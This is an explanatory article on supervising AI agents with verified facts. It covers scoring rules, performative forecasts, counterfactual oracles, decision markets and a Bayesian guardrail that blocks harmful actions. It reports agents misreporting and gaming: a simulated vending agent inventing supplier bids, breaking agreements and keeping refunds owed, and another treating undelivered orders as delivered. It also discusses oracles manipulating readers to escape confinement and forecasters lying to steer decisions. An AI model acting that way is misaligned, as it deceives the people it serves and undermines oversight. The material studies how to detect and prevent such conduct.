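# Using Verified Facts to Supervise AI Agents

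## What verified facts are and how they can supervise an agent

An AI agent is a computer system that takes actions to carry out a task. Most current agents run on a large language model, a program trained on very large collections of text to produce text. Additional software lets the model send emails, search databases, place orders and edit files, and returns the result of each step before the model chooses the next. Firms use agents for work such as programming, customer service and purchasing. Someone has to supervise these agents, but an agent can take far more steps in a day than a person can read.

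Developers have long trained language models partly on opinions, by having people or other models compare two answers and say which they prefer. They can give an opinion on any question, but they can prefer a wrong answer because it is fluent. Some questions allow a firmer check, such as whether a parcel arrived or a forecast came true. Supervision by verified facts uses such checks to train an agent, restrain it, or examine what it did.

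A verified factual judgement is a verdict of true or false on a statement about the world, reached by a stated checking procedure. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt et al., 2021), which proposes standards against machine falsehoods, calls this procedure the "ground truth process" and warns that every procedure anyone can specify will make errors. It also distinguishes truthfulness, which means avoiding false statements, from honesty, which means stating only what one believes. Testing honesty requires finding out what a machine believes, which is hard, and the notion of belief may not even apply to some systems. If false statements earn reward, a system can also satisfy an honesty rule by coming to believe them. Checking statements against the world avoids both problems, but it gives the same verdict to a lie and an innocent mistake. Partly for this reason, *Truthful AI* proposes penalising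 only those false statements that an AI system could feasibly have recognised as likely to be false.

### Four kinds of statement

Suppose a manufacturer's purchasing agent tells its employer four things in one week: the strike at the port ended on Monday, the agent ordered 400 bearings on Tuesday, the supplier will deliver them by Friday, and if the firm switches to another supplier, they will arrive by Thursday.

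The end of the strike is a past public event. News reports and official records settle whether it happened, and they usually exist by the time the agent makes the statement. Anyone with access to them can act as the resolver, meaning the person, group or program that establishes what happened. Much of the difficulty comes from the wording, since a strike may "end" when the union announces a deal or when the cranes move again. Metaculus, a website that collects forecasts, cites "When will the United States collapse?" as a poor question and prefers one about the country's score in a named report on freedom.

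The order on Tuesday is the agent's own past action, and the evidence for it is in private systems, some of which the agent may write to. In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao and colleagues (2026) list what an auditor needs before opening any record: the policy in force, the actions and period the claim covers, the records that would settle it and who writes each of them, and a decision rule. In their constructed teaching example, a firm claims that a person approves every external email. For one email in March, the agent's log contains a confirmation from its own chat window and the mail gateway's log shows a delivery, but the server that issues permissions has no approval for it. That single exception contradicts the claim if the server's log is complete. Supporting the claim takes much more evidence, because every email in scope must appear in a record that the agent does not write.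 An auditor can't learn from a log about emails that nobody entered in it. If a necessary record is missing, Zhao and colleagues say the auditor should return "undecidable" and state what is missing. Checking a report about a single step can require less evidence. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) compares what agents claim to have done with the records of their tool use.

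Nothing available on Tuesday can settle a question about Friday's delivery, so the resolver has to wait, and the rules for settling it should exist before the wait begins. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, recreated this situation with past events. One of their questions was whether the Trump administration would announce the suspension or end of its 50% tariffs on Indian imports before 1 March 2026. The model could read articles only up to 15 January, and a separate resolver then assigned the outcome from later articles without seeing the forecast. On forecasting websites, people resolve the questions. Metaculus makes the final decision on every question and, according to its guide for question writers, rejects most questions that would take an administrator more than about 15 minutes to resolve.

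The statement about the other supplier is a conditional of the form "if the agent does X, Y will follow." A resolver can settle it only if the agent does X. If the firm keeps its present supplier, nobody will ever observe when the other one would have delivered, so the statement can never be settled. This is a problem because a choice between actions depends on such statements, and at most one of them can be tested.

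### Three senses of "oracle"

Writers in three fields use "oracle" for something that answers or judges. In AI safety, it usually means an AI that can only answer questions. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) describes this design as a way to limit the impact of a potentially dangerous system, but notes that the system can still affect the world through its answers.

In blockchain software, an oracle is a service that reports outside facts to a smart contract, a program that moves money when certain conditions hold. The contract needs an oracle because it can read only the transactions on its own network. The documentation of Simplicity, a language for writing such contracts, describes a trusted party that signs statements about matters such as the winner of the 2026 Super Bowl or the price of bitcoin on a named exchange. The digital signature proves who made the statement,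 but not that the statement is true.

Software testers use the word "oracle" for whatever decides whether a program behaved correctly. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026), a literature review, gives the example of a function that identifies leap years. When the function returns "false" for 1900, the tester needs some way to know that 1900 was not a leap year, because it is divisible by 100 but not by 400. Agents are harder to check. In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) argue that checking the final answer misses wrong tools, steps taken in the wrong order and irreversible side effects. Test oracles also sometimes pass faulty programs and fail correct ones. *A Methodological Analysis of Empirical Studies in Quantum Software Testing* (2026) reserves the term "ground truth" for an ideal oracle that never makes either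 mistake.

From here on, "oracle" means any mechanism that judges factual statements, whether it relies on people, a market or a machine. "Oracle AI" refers to Armstrong and O'Rourke's question-answering system.

### Reward, gate and audit

A verified fact can be used to supervise an agent during training, just before an action, or after it. Evans and colleagues describe three similar uses for evaluations of truthfulness: setting a training objective, certifying a system before it goes into use, and judging complaints afterwards. Certification covers a whole system, while a gate checks one proposed action at a time.

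In reinforcement learning, or training by reward, the model produces several answers to the same question, a program scores each one, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make answers with above-average scores more likely. Turtel and colleagues trained their model for 200 steps, with 32 questions per step and eight answers per question. They scored only the final probability against the outcome, not the reasoning. A reward that an automatic check computes, without anyone judging the answer, is called a verifiable reward. In the bearings example, the program would wait until Friday, look up the warehouse's record of arrivals, and score the agent's Tuesday forecast. This kind of reward arrives late, and it can lead to reward hacking, in which the model satisfies the check without doing what the designers wanted to measure.

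A gate must approve or block an order before the buyer pays, when delivery is still in the future, so it can check a delivery promise only against facts that already exist, such as stock and dispatch times. *Agentic Commerce World* (2026) describes a simulated purchase in which a buyer wanted four units, but the authoritative supply record listed three in stock and an arrival time of six days. The agent, running on Claude Sonnet 5, read the record first and placed an order that allowed partial fulfilment, so the buyer paid for three units and waited for the fourth. If the agent had instead promised on Tuesday that all four would arrive by Friday, a gate with access to the same record could have stopped the order.

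The record is often missing. *IndustryLLM* (2026), a design for industrial purchasing, treats a supplier's unverified claim as "unknown" and keeps the item off the list of valid products. This is safe, but it also excludes suppliers who told the truth and could not document it. A gate may instead pass the case to a person. In a scenario from *Think Before You Act* (2026), an agent tries to place a $45,000 order with a verified supplier. Because the order is irreversible and exceeds a $10,000 threshold, the system suspends it until a manager approves. The gate applies a rule that people chose to an undisputed fact, the size of the order.

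An audit compares a promise with the outcome once its deadline has passed. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), a simulated year of online trading, includes suppliers that charge for a full order and ship only part of it. In one episode, an agent running on GPT-5.5 ordered 150, 250 and 250 units from such a supplier. No message showed the ordered and delivered quantities together, and the agent never compared its warehouse stock with its orders. Subtracting the quantity delivered from the quantity ordered would have revealed the shortfall. Over the year, the agent sent 17 orders to suppliers of this type.

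Checking a false statement late can do harm if the agent has already built further actions on it. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) had language models run a simulated vending machine. In its shortest run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now an old model, treated its orders as delivered before they had arrived and failed to restock the machine. It then decided to close the business, and when the $2 daily fee continued, it tried to contact the FBI. A gate that checked the storage inventory for the orders would have caught the error at the first restocking. An audit at the end of the month could have explained the loss but not prevented it, though its findings could still serve as rewards in later training.

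### Scoring a probability

An agent that is unsure whether a delivery will arrive on Friday should give a probability, but one delivery cannot show whether "70%" was right. Forecasters therefore use scoring rules. A scoring rule is proper if reporting the probability you believe gives the best expected score, and strictly proper if every other report gives a worse one. The best-known example is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, so lower scores are better. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not.

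Suppose a forecaster believes the bearings have a 70% chance of arriving on time. If she reports 70%, her loss is 0.09 if they arrive on time and 0.49 if they don't, so her expected loss is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If she reports 90%, her expected loss is 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25. In general, if she believes *p* and reports *r*, her expected loss is *p*(1 − *p*) + (*r* − *p*)². Only the second term depends on her report, and it is zero when she reports her true belief.

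The log score instead takes the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. It is also strictly proper, and putting a minus sign in front turns it into a loss. The two rules compare as follows for the same forecaster.

| Reported probability | Expected Brier loss | Expected log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 70% (her belief) | 0.21 | 0.61 |
| 90% | 0.25 | 0.76 |
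| 99% | 0.29 | 1.39 |
| 100% | 0.30 | infinite |

The log and Brier scores differ mainly for probabilities near 0 or 1. The log score can give an infinite loss, which is unusable in training, so programmers cap it. The Brier score needs no cap. *AlphaBet* (2026) proves that the log score stops being proper if the program treats every probability below 0.001 as 0.001. A forecaster facing a 1-in-2,000 event then scores better on average by calling it impossible than by reporting its true probability.

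Many training schemes use a cruder reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A correct "yes" then earns the same whether the model was 55% or 99% sure, and *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) predicts that this will make models overconfident. One remedy is to add a score for stated confidence to the reward for correctness. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) shows that with the Brier score the expected reward always rises with the chance that the answer is correct, while with the log score it can fall. With the log score, using natural logarithms and equal weights, an answer with a 27% chance of being right earns about −0.31 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of zero earns 0. The reward therefore favours the wrong answer, even though the stated confidence is truthful in both cases.

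Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. When a calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. Turtel and colleagues measure calibration by sorting forecasts into ten bins and averaging the gap between forecast and frequency, with more weight on bins that hold more forecasts. Good calibration does not require much knowledge. Of their 965 test questions, 28.5% resolved to "yes", so a program that answered 28.5% every time would have been perfectly calibrated, with a Brier score of 0.20. A better-informed forecaster could be equally calibrated and have a much lower (better) Brier score.

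Proper scoring also assumes that the forecast doesn't affect the event and that someone will observe the outcome. Conditional forecasts break the second assumption. *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (2012) models a decision maker who asks an expert about several actions and then takes one, so the outcomes of the others are never observed. Suppose that supplier A has a 60% chance of delivering on time, supplier B has a 10% chance, and the firm will pick whichever gets the higher forecast. An honest expert sends the firm to A and has an expected Brier loss of 0.24. An expert who gives A a 5% chance and accurately gives B 10% sends the firm to B and has an expected loss of only 0.09. The firm gets the worse supplier, and the false forecast for A is never scored.

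Even without such gaps, a good score shows only that statements are true. Evans and colleagues treat truthfulness as a separate research problem from alignment, the effort to build AI that is motivated to help people achieve their goals, though they suggest that a powerful truthful system might help to find aligned actions. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* describes a recent simulation in which Claude Opus 5 reached a record average balance of $11,182 while inventing supplier bids, breaking agreements with rival agents and ignoring complaints that should have led to refunds. The test measured profit, so it is weak evidence about factual accuracy. An auditor could have exposed the invented bids by checking whether they existed, but an agent may know that a customer is owed a refund and still keep the money.

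## Theory: scoring predictions that influence what happens

Proper scoring rules assume that a forecast does not affect the event it predicts. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) notes that McCarthy stated this assumption explicitly in 1956. Many useful forecasts break it. A firm that reads a forecast of late delivery may order elsewhere, and drivers who hear a forecast of a traffic jam may take another road. Forecasts that influence the events they predict are called performative.

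### Forecasts that make themselves true or false

A forecast is self-fulfilling if announcing it brings the event about. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of a prediction that a stock will rise, which can prompt investors to bid up the price. They also model the effect with 26 fictional companies, whose profits range from 0 to 25 if nobody sees a forecast. When investors and customers see one, a company's profit becomes 70% of its profit without a forecast plus 60% of the forecast. A company that would have earned 6 therefore earns 7.8 after a forecast of 6, so the forecast is wrong. A forecast of 10.5 would be right, since 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5.

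A forecaster scored on the published accounts gets the best score by announcing 10.5. A resolver who compares the forecast with the accounts will find that they match exactly, even though the forecast produced part of the profit it predicted. This model has only one self-consistent forecast per company. If a situation has several, an accuracy score gives the forecaster no reason to prefer the one that is best for everybody else.

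Other forecasts cause outcomes that make them wrong. In a simplified example from Boeken and colleagues, policy makers impose social distancing if the forecast chance of many Covid-19 cases is above 50%, and distancing always works. Any forecast above 50% therefore leads to few cases, and any forecast of 50% or less leads to many. Even a forecaster with perfect knowledge of the epidemic and the policy makers cannot give a correct probability.

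### The counterfactual oracle

Armstrong and O'Rourke wanted a question-answering AI that would gain nothing by influencing its readers. They assumed the worst about it: at least one possible answer would lead to its release from confinement, and release would bring it the highest possible reward. Switching the system off before anyone reads the answer removes the motive to manipulate, because the readers' reactions come too late to earn it anything. Unfortunately, this also removes the motive to answer well. Their "counterfactual oracle" restores that motive by scoring a few answers that nobody reads. It works as follows:

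1. A person asks about a measurable quantity *F*, such as a company's share price in three months, and the oracle gives an answer *o*.
2. A random draw determines whether an "erasure" takes place. The chance of one is small.
3. In an erasure, nobody ever sees the answer. An automatic system waits three months, takes the price from a source fixed in advance, and gives the oracle a proper score.
4. Without an erasure, the oracle receives zero and shuts down. Only then do people read the answer.

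The reward is *R* = *I*<sub>E</sub> × *S*(*F*, *o*), where *I*<sub>E</sub> equals 1 in an erasure and 0 otherwise, and *S* is a proper scoring rule that compares the oracle's answer *o* with the quantity it predicts, *F*. Every answer that people read earns zero, whatever they do after reading it. The oracle's expected reward is the chance of an erasure multiplied by its expected score in an erasure. The oracle cannot change that chance, so even if it is only 1%, the best answer is still the expected value of *F* in a world where nobody reads the answer.

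Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network in this way on their 26 companies. Its error fell to zero on erased forecasts but not on published ones, because it kept predicting 6 for a company that then earned 7.8. The design is meant to produce this result. Such a forecast would be useful to a health ministry that wants to know how many infections to expect without a warning, but not to an investor who wants to know what the company will earn after everyone has seen the forecast.

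The argument depends on three assumptions. First, the automatic checker must resist manipulation, since it is the only reader whose reaction still affects the reward. If an answer could corrupt the checker or its data source, the oracle would again have an incentive to write such an answer. Second, each question must be a separate episode, and the oracle must be indifferent to rewards in later episodes. Otherwise it could increase those rewards by giving answers that influence what people ask next. Third, the oracle must not learn in advance whether an erasure will occur. If it knew that people would read the answer, every answer would earn zero reward, and it would have no reason to choose an accurate one.

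When an erasure occurs, the user must do without the answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke explain that asking a second oracle the same question would spoil the method, because the first oracle might foresee this and predict a world in which people read the second oracle's answer. Learning is also slow, because only erasures provide feedback. With one erasure per hundred questions, collecting 1,000 scored answers takes about 100,000 questions. The designers can speed this up by asking many questions within one erasure and adding up the scores.

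The checker must also be able to settle the question when nobody has read the answer. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's example, an oracle is asked whether a medical treatment will work. It has a reason to answer well only if doctors test the treatment when its answer is erased. In *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, Holtman (2021) builds a counterfactual oracle as part of a broader design approach, in which a system finds the best choice in a deliberately altered model of the world and then makes that choice in the real one.

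Armstrong and O'Rourke's second design, the low-bandwidth oracle, lets people read every answer but limits the oracle to a short list of answers that people consider safe. The outcome can depend on the answer, so they recommend questions for which announcing the answer does not change which answer is best. Choosing a research project to fund is harder, because the funder never learns how the rejected projects would have done. They suggest also funding a project drawn at random, as a comparison, and rewarding the oracle for the difference between the two projects' results.

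### Forecasts used to choose an action

The choice between two suppliers described earlier is one case of a general problem. Suppose action A succeeds 60% of the time and action B 20%. A manager asks a forecaster for each action's probability of success, takes the action with the higher forecast, and pays the forecaster 1 minus the Brier score of that forecast. As with the suppliers, nobody scores the other forecast.

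If the forecaster is honest, the manager takes A. The expected Brier score is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, and the expected pay is 0.76. If the forecaster instead gives A a 10% chance and truthfully gives B 20%, the manager takes B. The expected Brier score is then 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, and the expected pay rises to 0.84. The manager is therefore paying the forecaster more to steer her towards the worse action, which lowers her chance of success from 60% to 20%.

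The forecaster gains the extra 0.08 because B usually fails, which makes its result easier to predict than A's. Even a perfect forecaster has an expected Brier score of *p*(1 − *p*), which is largest when *p* is 50%. With A at 60%, understating A raises the forecaster's expected pay whenever B's true chance is below 40%. Overstating B in this example would lower expected pay to about 0.68, because the forecaster would have to put B above 60%, and the manager would then take B and score that forecast. The log score creates the same incentive to understate A, with an expected loss of 0.67 for an honest forecast of A and 0.50 for B.

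An audit of past forecasts would not expose the deception. If the manager faced the same choice 1,000 times, she would choose B every time, based on a forecast of 20%, and about 200 attempts would succeed. The forecaster's record would be almost perfectly calibrated, because the only false forecast, the 10% for A, would never be tested if she never chose A.

Decision markets, proposed by the economist Robin Hanson, have the same weakness. A decision market has a separate market forecast for each available action, and the decision maker acts on the results (futarchy applies the idea to government). Trades about the actions not taken are cancelled. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2011) describes a project manager who uses one to hire a developer. The market gives A a 60% chance of finishing on time and B an 80% chance, while one expert believes the true figures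 are 70% and 80%. Participants earn money for improving the previous forecast. If the expert corrects only A's figure, the manager hires B and the expert earns nothing. If the expert also pushes B's forecast below 70%, the manager hires A and the expert is paid for the correction. As in the A/B example, the manager hires the worse candidate, but here the expert's motive is to profit from knowing something about A that the market forecast doesn't reflect.

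Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that no scoring rule can prevent this in a decision market that always selects the action with the best forecast. They also showed that a manager can pay a single expert in a way that reveals the best action, but not in a way that makes honest forecasts of every action the expert's uniquely best report. Chen and colleagues extended the impossibility result to any decision rule that sometimes gives an action zero probability.

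Their proof compares two experts who agree about everything except action B, which the manager will certainly not take. No observable event depends on their disagreement, so under any payment formula, a given report has the same expected pay for both experts. If the first expert's honest report earns at least as much as the second's, the second expert can copy the first one's report and do at least as well as by being honest.

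### Giving every action a chance

Chen and colleagues have the manager choose at random, with some chance for every action, so she sometimes gets the missing observations. She then divides the score by the chance of the action chosen. For an action with a 5% chance, she pays 20 times the normal score, but only one time in twenty. The two factors cancel, so the expected pay is the sum of the ordinary scores for all the actions, as if she could observe every outcome.

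Suppose she gives A, which has the higher forecast, a 95% chance and B a 5% chance. An honest forecaster then faces these possibilities:

| Result | Chance | Ordinary score | Payment after division |
|---|---|---|---|
| A taken, succeeds | 57% | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| A taken, fails | 38% | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| B taken, succeeds | 1% | 0.36 | 7.20 |
| B taken, fails | 4% | 0.96 | 19.20 |

The expected payment is 1.60, which is 0.76 for A plus 0.84 for B. Claiming that A has only a 10% chance lowers it to 1.35, and making B the more likely choice no longer brings any benefit.

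The manager's chance of success falls from 60% to 58%, because she must carry out B whenever the draw selects it. The payments also vary much more, with a standard deviation of about 3.65, compared with 0.10 when she always takes A and pays the ordinary score. More than half of the expected payment comes from the one case in twenty in which she takes B. A program that learns from such rewards would receive a very noisy signal.

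The manager can reduce the loss in her chance of success only by risking a larger payment. If B's chance is 0.1%, she loses 0.04 percentage points of success, but a failed B then costs her 960. Chen and colleagues prove that the worst-case loss has no upper limit as the chance of any action approaches zero. Since the expected payment stays the same, they recommend making the preferred action as likely as the budget allows. If the manager can pay at most 100, she could lower B's chance to 1%.

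Some actions are too dangerous to take even once in a thousand cases. The manager can remove them from the list before the draw, but the method then gives forecasters no reason to predict their outcomes honestly. This limits its use for supervising AI agents, where the most important question may be what a harmful action would do.

*Securities Based Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2021) turns the repair into a market with ordinary trading. According to the paper, forecasters do not need to know the exact chance of each action in advance, provided they trust that every action has some chance of being taken. A security for B pays out only if the manager takes B and B succeeds. If the manager had a 5% chance of taking B, the security pays $20 instead of $1. A trader who thinks B would succeed 20% of the time values the security at 0.05 × 0.20 × $20 = $0.20. Traders pay in advance, so they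 never owe anything afterwards, but they get no refund if the manager takes A.

*Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2022) tested whether simple programs learn to respond to these incentives. A simulated decision maker chose between two urns, aiming to pick a "red" one. Two thirds of the balls in a red urn were red, compared with one third in the other type. Each program drew balls as private evidence and reported the chance that each urn was red. When the decision maker took the favoured urn 90% of the time and the other 10%, the programs learned to report accurately. The decision maker still picked fewer red urns than an ideal calculation would have, because it sometimes chose the less favoured urn at random.

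When it always took the favoured urn, most programs working alone still learned to report honestly, although dishonest reports would have earned more. Some learned to understate one urn after drawing a red ball from the other, much as the forecaster above understates A. None learned to do this after drawing a blue ball. A blue ball makes its own urn look worse, so the program would have had to understate the other urn by a lot to change the choice, and every smaller lie lost reward. The programs learned by small adjustments and never reached a lie that large. This is weak evidence that more capable systems would be honest, because they might work out the large lie directly.

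In groups of three, the first program learned to overstate its forecasts for both urns, and the later programs corrected them. The final forecasts were accurate, but the first program received most of the reward.

### Scoring a proxy or sharing the result

A manager can avoid choosing at random if she scores the forecasts against something other than the action's outcome. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2023) describes a manager who holds a private signal about one of the actions, such as a test result. The forecasters state how likely a favourable signal is for each action, and she scores them against the signal she has. Their pay no longer depends on what she does, so she can always take the action that looks best.

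The drawback is that forecasters answer a less direct question. In the simulation by Wang and Pfeiffer, an action that would succeed gives a favourable signal two thirds of the time, and one that would fail gives it one third of the time. A forecaster who believes that action A has a 60% chance of success and action B has a 20% chance should therefore predict a 53% chance of a favourable signal for A and 40% for B. The gap between the actions shrinks from 40 points to 13, and an error of one point in the forecast becomes an error of three points in the implied chance of success. Even so, after about five million rounds, the simulated forecasters had learned well enough that the decision maker's choices were as successful as choices calculated from all the signals.

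The method requires the signals to be independent given the true outcome, and the forecasters must not learn the manager's signal before they report. If her test has a systematic flaw, it rewards forecasters for predicting the flawed result. A manager without a signal can get one from an adviser in exchange for a share of her reward, but the adviser must not collude with the forecasters. She can also use peer prediction, which scores people's answers by comparing them with each other.

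Sharing the reward works for a single forecaster even without a proxy. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2020), whose result Boeken and colleagues restate, showed that a forecaster who receives a share of the decision maker's utility (the value she places on the result) can do no better than to report honestly. If success is worth 1 and the forecaster receives the full amount, honesty earns 0.60 in the A/B example and steering the manager to B earns 0.20. But a forecast of 99% for A leads to the same action and also earns 0.60, so the rule encourages good recommendations without ensuring that the probabilities are accurate.

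It also gives the forecaster a stake in the result, which Armstrong and O'Rourke deliberately removed from their oracle. This may do little harm if the forecaster can only forecast, but an agent that can also act gains from anything that raises the measured result, even if the manager would disapprove.

Some forecasters already have a stake that the manager did not create. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) gives the example of a mayor who will hold a ceremony in the park unless rain is likely. If the forecast chance of rain is above 50%, say, she will rent a banquet hall instead, and the weather forecaster is related to the hall's owner. If the forecaster believes the chance is 40%, reporting just over 50% worsens the expected Brier score by only (0.5 − 0.4)² = 0.01, so a small favour from the owner is enough to make lying worthwhile.

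Boutilier's remedy is to subtract the value of the favour from the forecaster's pay whenever the forecast leads to the hall. The mayor must therefore know how much the favour is worth. If it is worth 0.05 and she subtracts only 0.03, a forecaster who puts the chance of rain between about 36% and 50% still has an incentive to lie, because 0.02 of the favour's value remains. Boutilier proves that limits on the mayor's uncertainty also limit this incentive, the size of the lie and the mayor's loss. Such limits may be hard to establish for an AI system, because nobody can yet list everything a trained system might prefer.

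### What conditional forecasts achieve

Boeken and colleagues asked when a correct performative forecast exists, and which payments would make a forecaster report it. Forecasting the outcome of each possible response separately helps with the first question. In the Covid-19 example, no single forecast could be right, but the pair "many cases without distancing, few cases with it" is right and stays right after the policy makers read it.

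This works only if the forecast influences the outcome through the response it names and in no other way. If the forecast also frightened people into staying at home, whatever the government did, the number of cases without distancing would again depend on the forecast. Boeken and colleagues prove that if one knows only which variables influence which, and not how, this condition is necessary and sufficient to guarantee that a correct forecast exists. They admit that the condition may be hard to justify in practice.

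Even when a correct forecast exists, a forecaster may have no incentive to report it. Their new impossibility theorem concerns ordinary scoring rules, which depend only on the outcome and the forecast for the action taken. For any such rule that meets a mild condition, some way of reacting to forecasts makes a false forecast score better than the correct one. The proof uses a decision maker who responds to honest forecasts by taking an action whose outcome is hard to predict, and to one particular false forecast by taking an action whose outcome is easier to predict. The easier prediction can raise the score by more than the error lowers it. The forecast for the action taken can therefore be false, whereas in the A/B example it was true. Giving every action some chance of being taken does not help unless the scoring rule also changes.

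One such change is to divide the score by the chance of the action, as Chen and colleagues do, but the decision maker has to know that chance. A manager who draws lots knows it, while a government reacting to an epidemic forecast probably does not. Boeken and colleagues say it is unclear whether anyone can estimate the required weights without bias.

They offer two other solutions. The first pays the forecaster a share of the decision maker's utility plus a small accuracy score. If the decision maker knows that the expected values of any two actions differ by more than some amount, she can multiply the accuracy score by that amount without giving the forecaster a reason to steer her to a worse action. In the A/B example the gap is 0.40, so she could pay 1 for success plus 0.3 times the accuracy score. The forecaster then does strictly best by reporting honestly about A. The forecast for B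 is still unchecked, so the forecaster can give B any figure that leaves A ahead.

The second solution from Boeken and colleagues removes the reward for steering decisions toward predictable actions. Such steering improves a forecaster's score because it lowers *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the true chance of success. This is the part of the expected Brier score that even a perfect forecaster cannot avoid. They therefore score only an estimate of the remaining part, the squared gap between the forecast and *p*. The estimate requires repeated cases under the same forecast, with at least two observations for each action scored. If a manager takes A ten times on a forecast of 60% and it succeeds seven times, the raw squared error is 0.01. Subtracting 0.7 × 0.3 / 9 to correct for random variation in the success rate gives about −0.013. A single estimate can be negative, but the average for a correct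 forecast is zero.

The expected payments in the A/B example show how the methods differ. B's forecast is 20% in every column, and the second row assumes the 95% and 5% chances used above.

| Payment rule | Honest: A 60% | Understated: A 10% | Overstated: A 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary score for the action taken | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.67 |
| Score divided by the action's chance | 1.60 | 1.35 | 1.51 |
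| Full share of the result | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Share plus 0.3 × accuracy score | 0.83 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| Minus the estimated squared error | 0 | 0 | −0.09 |

Only dividing by the action's probability gives the forecaster a strict incentive to be honest about both actions, and only because the manager sometimes takes the worse one. Under the estimated squared error, a forecaster does not profit from steering the manager's choice, but is not penalized for understating A either. Hudson's 2025 proposal, which Boeken and colleagues also mention, has several forecasters compete in a zero-sum game. Equally informed forecasters then gain no advantage over each other from an action whose outcome is easy to predict.

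These results describe a forecaster that works out how its report will change the decision. Boeken and colleagues also consider one that only fits its conditional forecasts to past data and cannot calculate whether steering the decision would improve its score. Training that ignores a prediction's downstream effects aims to produce this kind of forecaster. Boeken and colleagues show that its forecasts become correct, and that retraining leaves them unchanged, if the forecast affects the outcome only through the action and every action has some chance of being taken. The last condition matters even when the forecaster has no motive to deceive. If an early forecast for A is too low by accident and the manager always takes B, no data about A will arrive to correct it.

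## Theory: a trained predictor that blocks harmful actions

Choosing at random, as Chen and colleagues propose, doesn't help with actions that are too dangerous to try even once. Their harm has to be estimated from other evidence so that they can be blocked in advance. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award in 2018, and several groups of co-authors propose doing this with a predictor that sits between the agent and the world. The agent proposes an action, the predictor estimates the probability that it will cause harm, and a simple program blocks the action if the estimate is above a threshold. This method doesn't require a trustworthy agent, but it does require an honest predictor.

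### A cautious estimate of harm

Several theories about the world may fit the data but differ on whether an action is safe. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) assume that one theory on a list is true, without knowing which. Each theory implies a probability for every observation and a probability of harm for every action. A program starts with a prior probability for each theory, multiplies it by the probability of the observed data under that theory, and rescales the results so they add up to 1. The result is the Bayesian posterior, which is how plausible each theory is given the data.

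Suppose a software agent wants to delete an old database, and three theories remain.

| Theory | Posterior | Chance of harm from deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing uses the database | 60% | 0.1% |
| A reporting tool uses it | 30% | 1% |
| The payment system uses it | 10% | 40% |

The average chance of harm, weighted by the posterior, is 4.4%, so a guardrail with a 5% threshold would allow the deletion, even though the chance of harm is 40% under one fairly plausible theory. Bengio and colleagues compare this to a committee of experts in which one unknown member is right. A vote fails if that member is in the minority. Listening to the most worried member is safer, provided no member has an absurd theory.

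A number called α sets how plausible a theory must be to count. The program keeps a theory if its posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of that theory and all the more plausible ones. For the payment theory this ratio is 0.10, and for the reporting theory it is 0.30/0.90, or 0.33. With α at 0.2, the program drops the payment theory, and the highest chance of harm under the remaining theories is 1%. With α at 0.05, it keeps all three theories, and the highest chance is 40%. The program blocks the action if the highest chance is above the threshold *C*.

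Misleading data can lower the posterior of the true theory, but the chance that it ever falls below a fraction δ of its prior is at most δ. So if α is smaller than δ times the prior of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the program never discards the true theory, and its estimate is never lower than the true probability of harm. This guarantee requires a very small α. With 1,024 equally likely theories and δ at 5%, α must be below 0.00005, so the program will keep many implausible theories and raise many false alarms.

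The program can use a simpler rule if the observations are independent draws from one fixed source. It picks the theory with the highest product of posterior and chance of harm, which in the example is the payment theory. After enough data, the chance of harm under the chosen theory is at least as high as the true chance. The theorem does not specify how much data is enough. An agent that chooses its own actions changes what it observes, which breaks the independence assumption.

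### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested both rules in a simulated game. An agent chooses repeatedly among ten actions, each with a known set of yes/no features. A hidden list determines which of ten possible features count towards the reward. The reward is the number of those features the chosen action has, plus random noise. The agent can make up to 25 choices, but a reward above a set limit causes an explosion that ends the game. The agent favours high rewards, so it tends to choose dangerous actions. There are 1,024 possible lists, and the program can calculate the posterior over all of them.

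For comparison, one guardrail was given the hidden list. It prevented nearly all explosions at low thresholds but allowed many when the threshold, *C*, was 10%. The threshold applies to each action separately, and 25 actions with a 10% risk each have a 93% chance of causing at least one explosion. To keep the total risk below 1%, the threshold would have to be about 0.04%.

With a guardrail that used the posterior average, the agent never exploded at low thresholds but often did at higher ones. The cautious rule's results depended heavily on α. With α near 0, it blocked almost every action, so the agent rarely exploded and earned little. With α near 1, it blocked few actions, and explosions were common. At values in between, it did about as well as the posterior average, sometimes with more explosions and sometimes with fewer. The simpler rule was about as conservative as the cautious rule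 with a low α.

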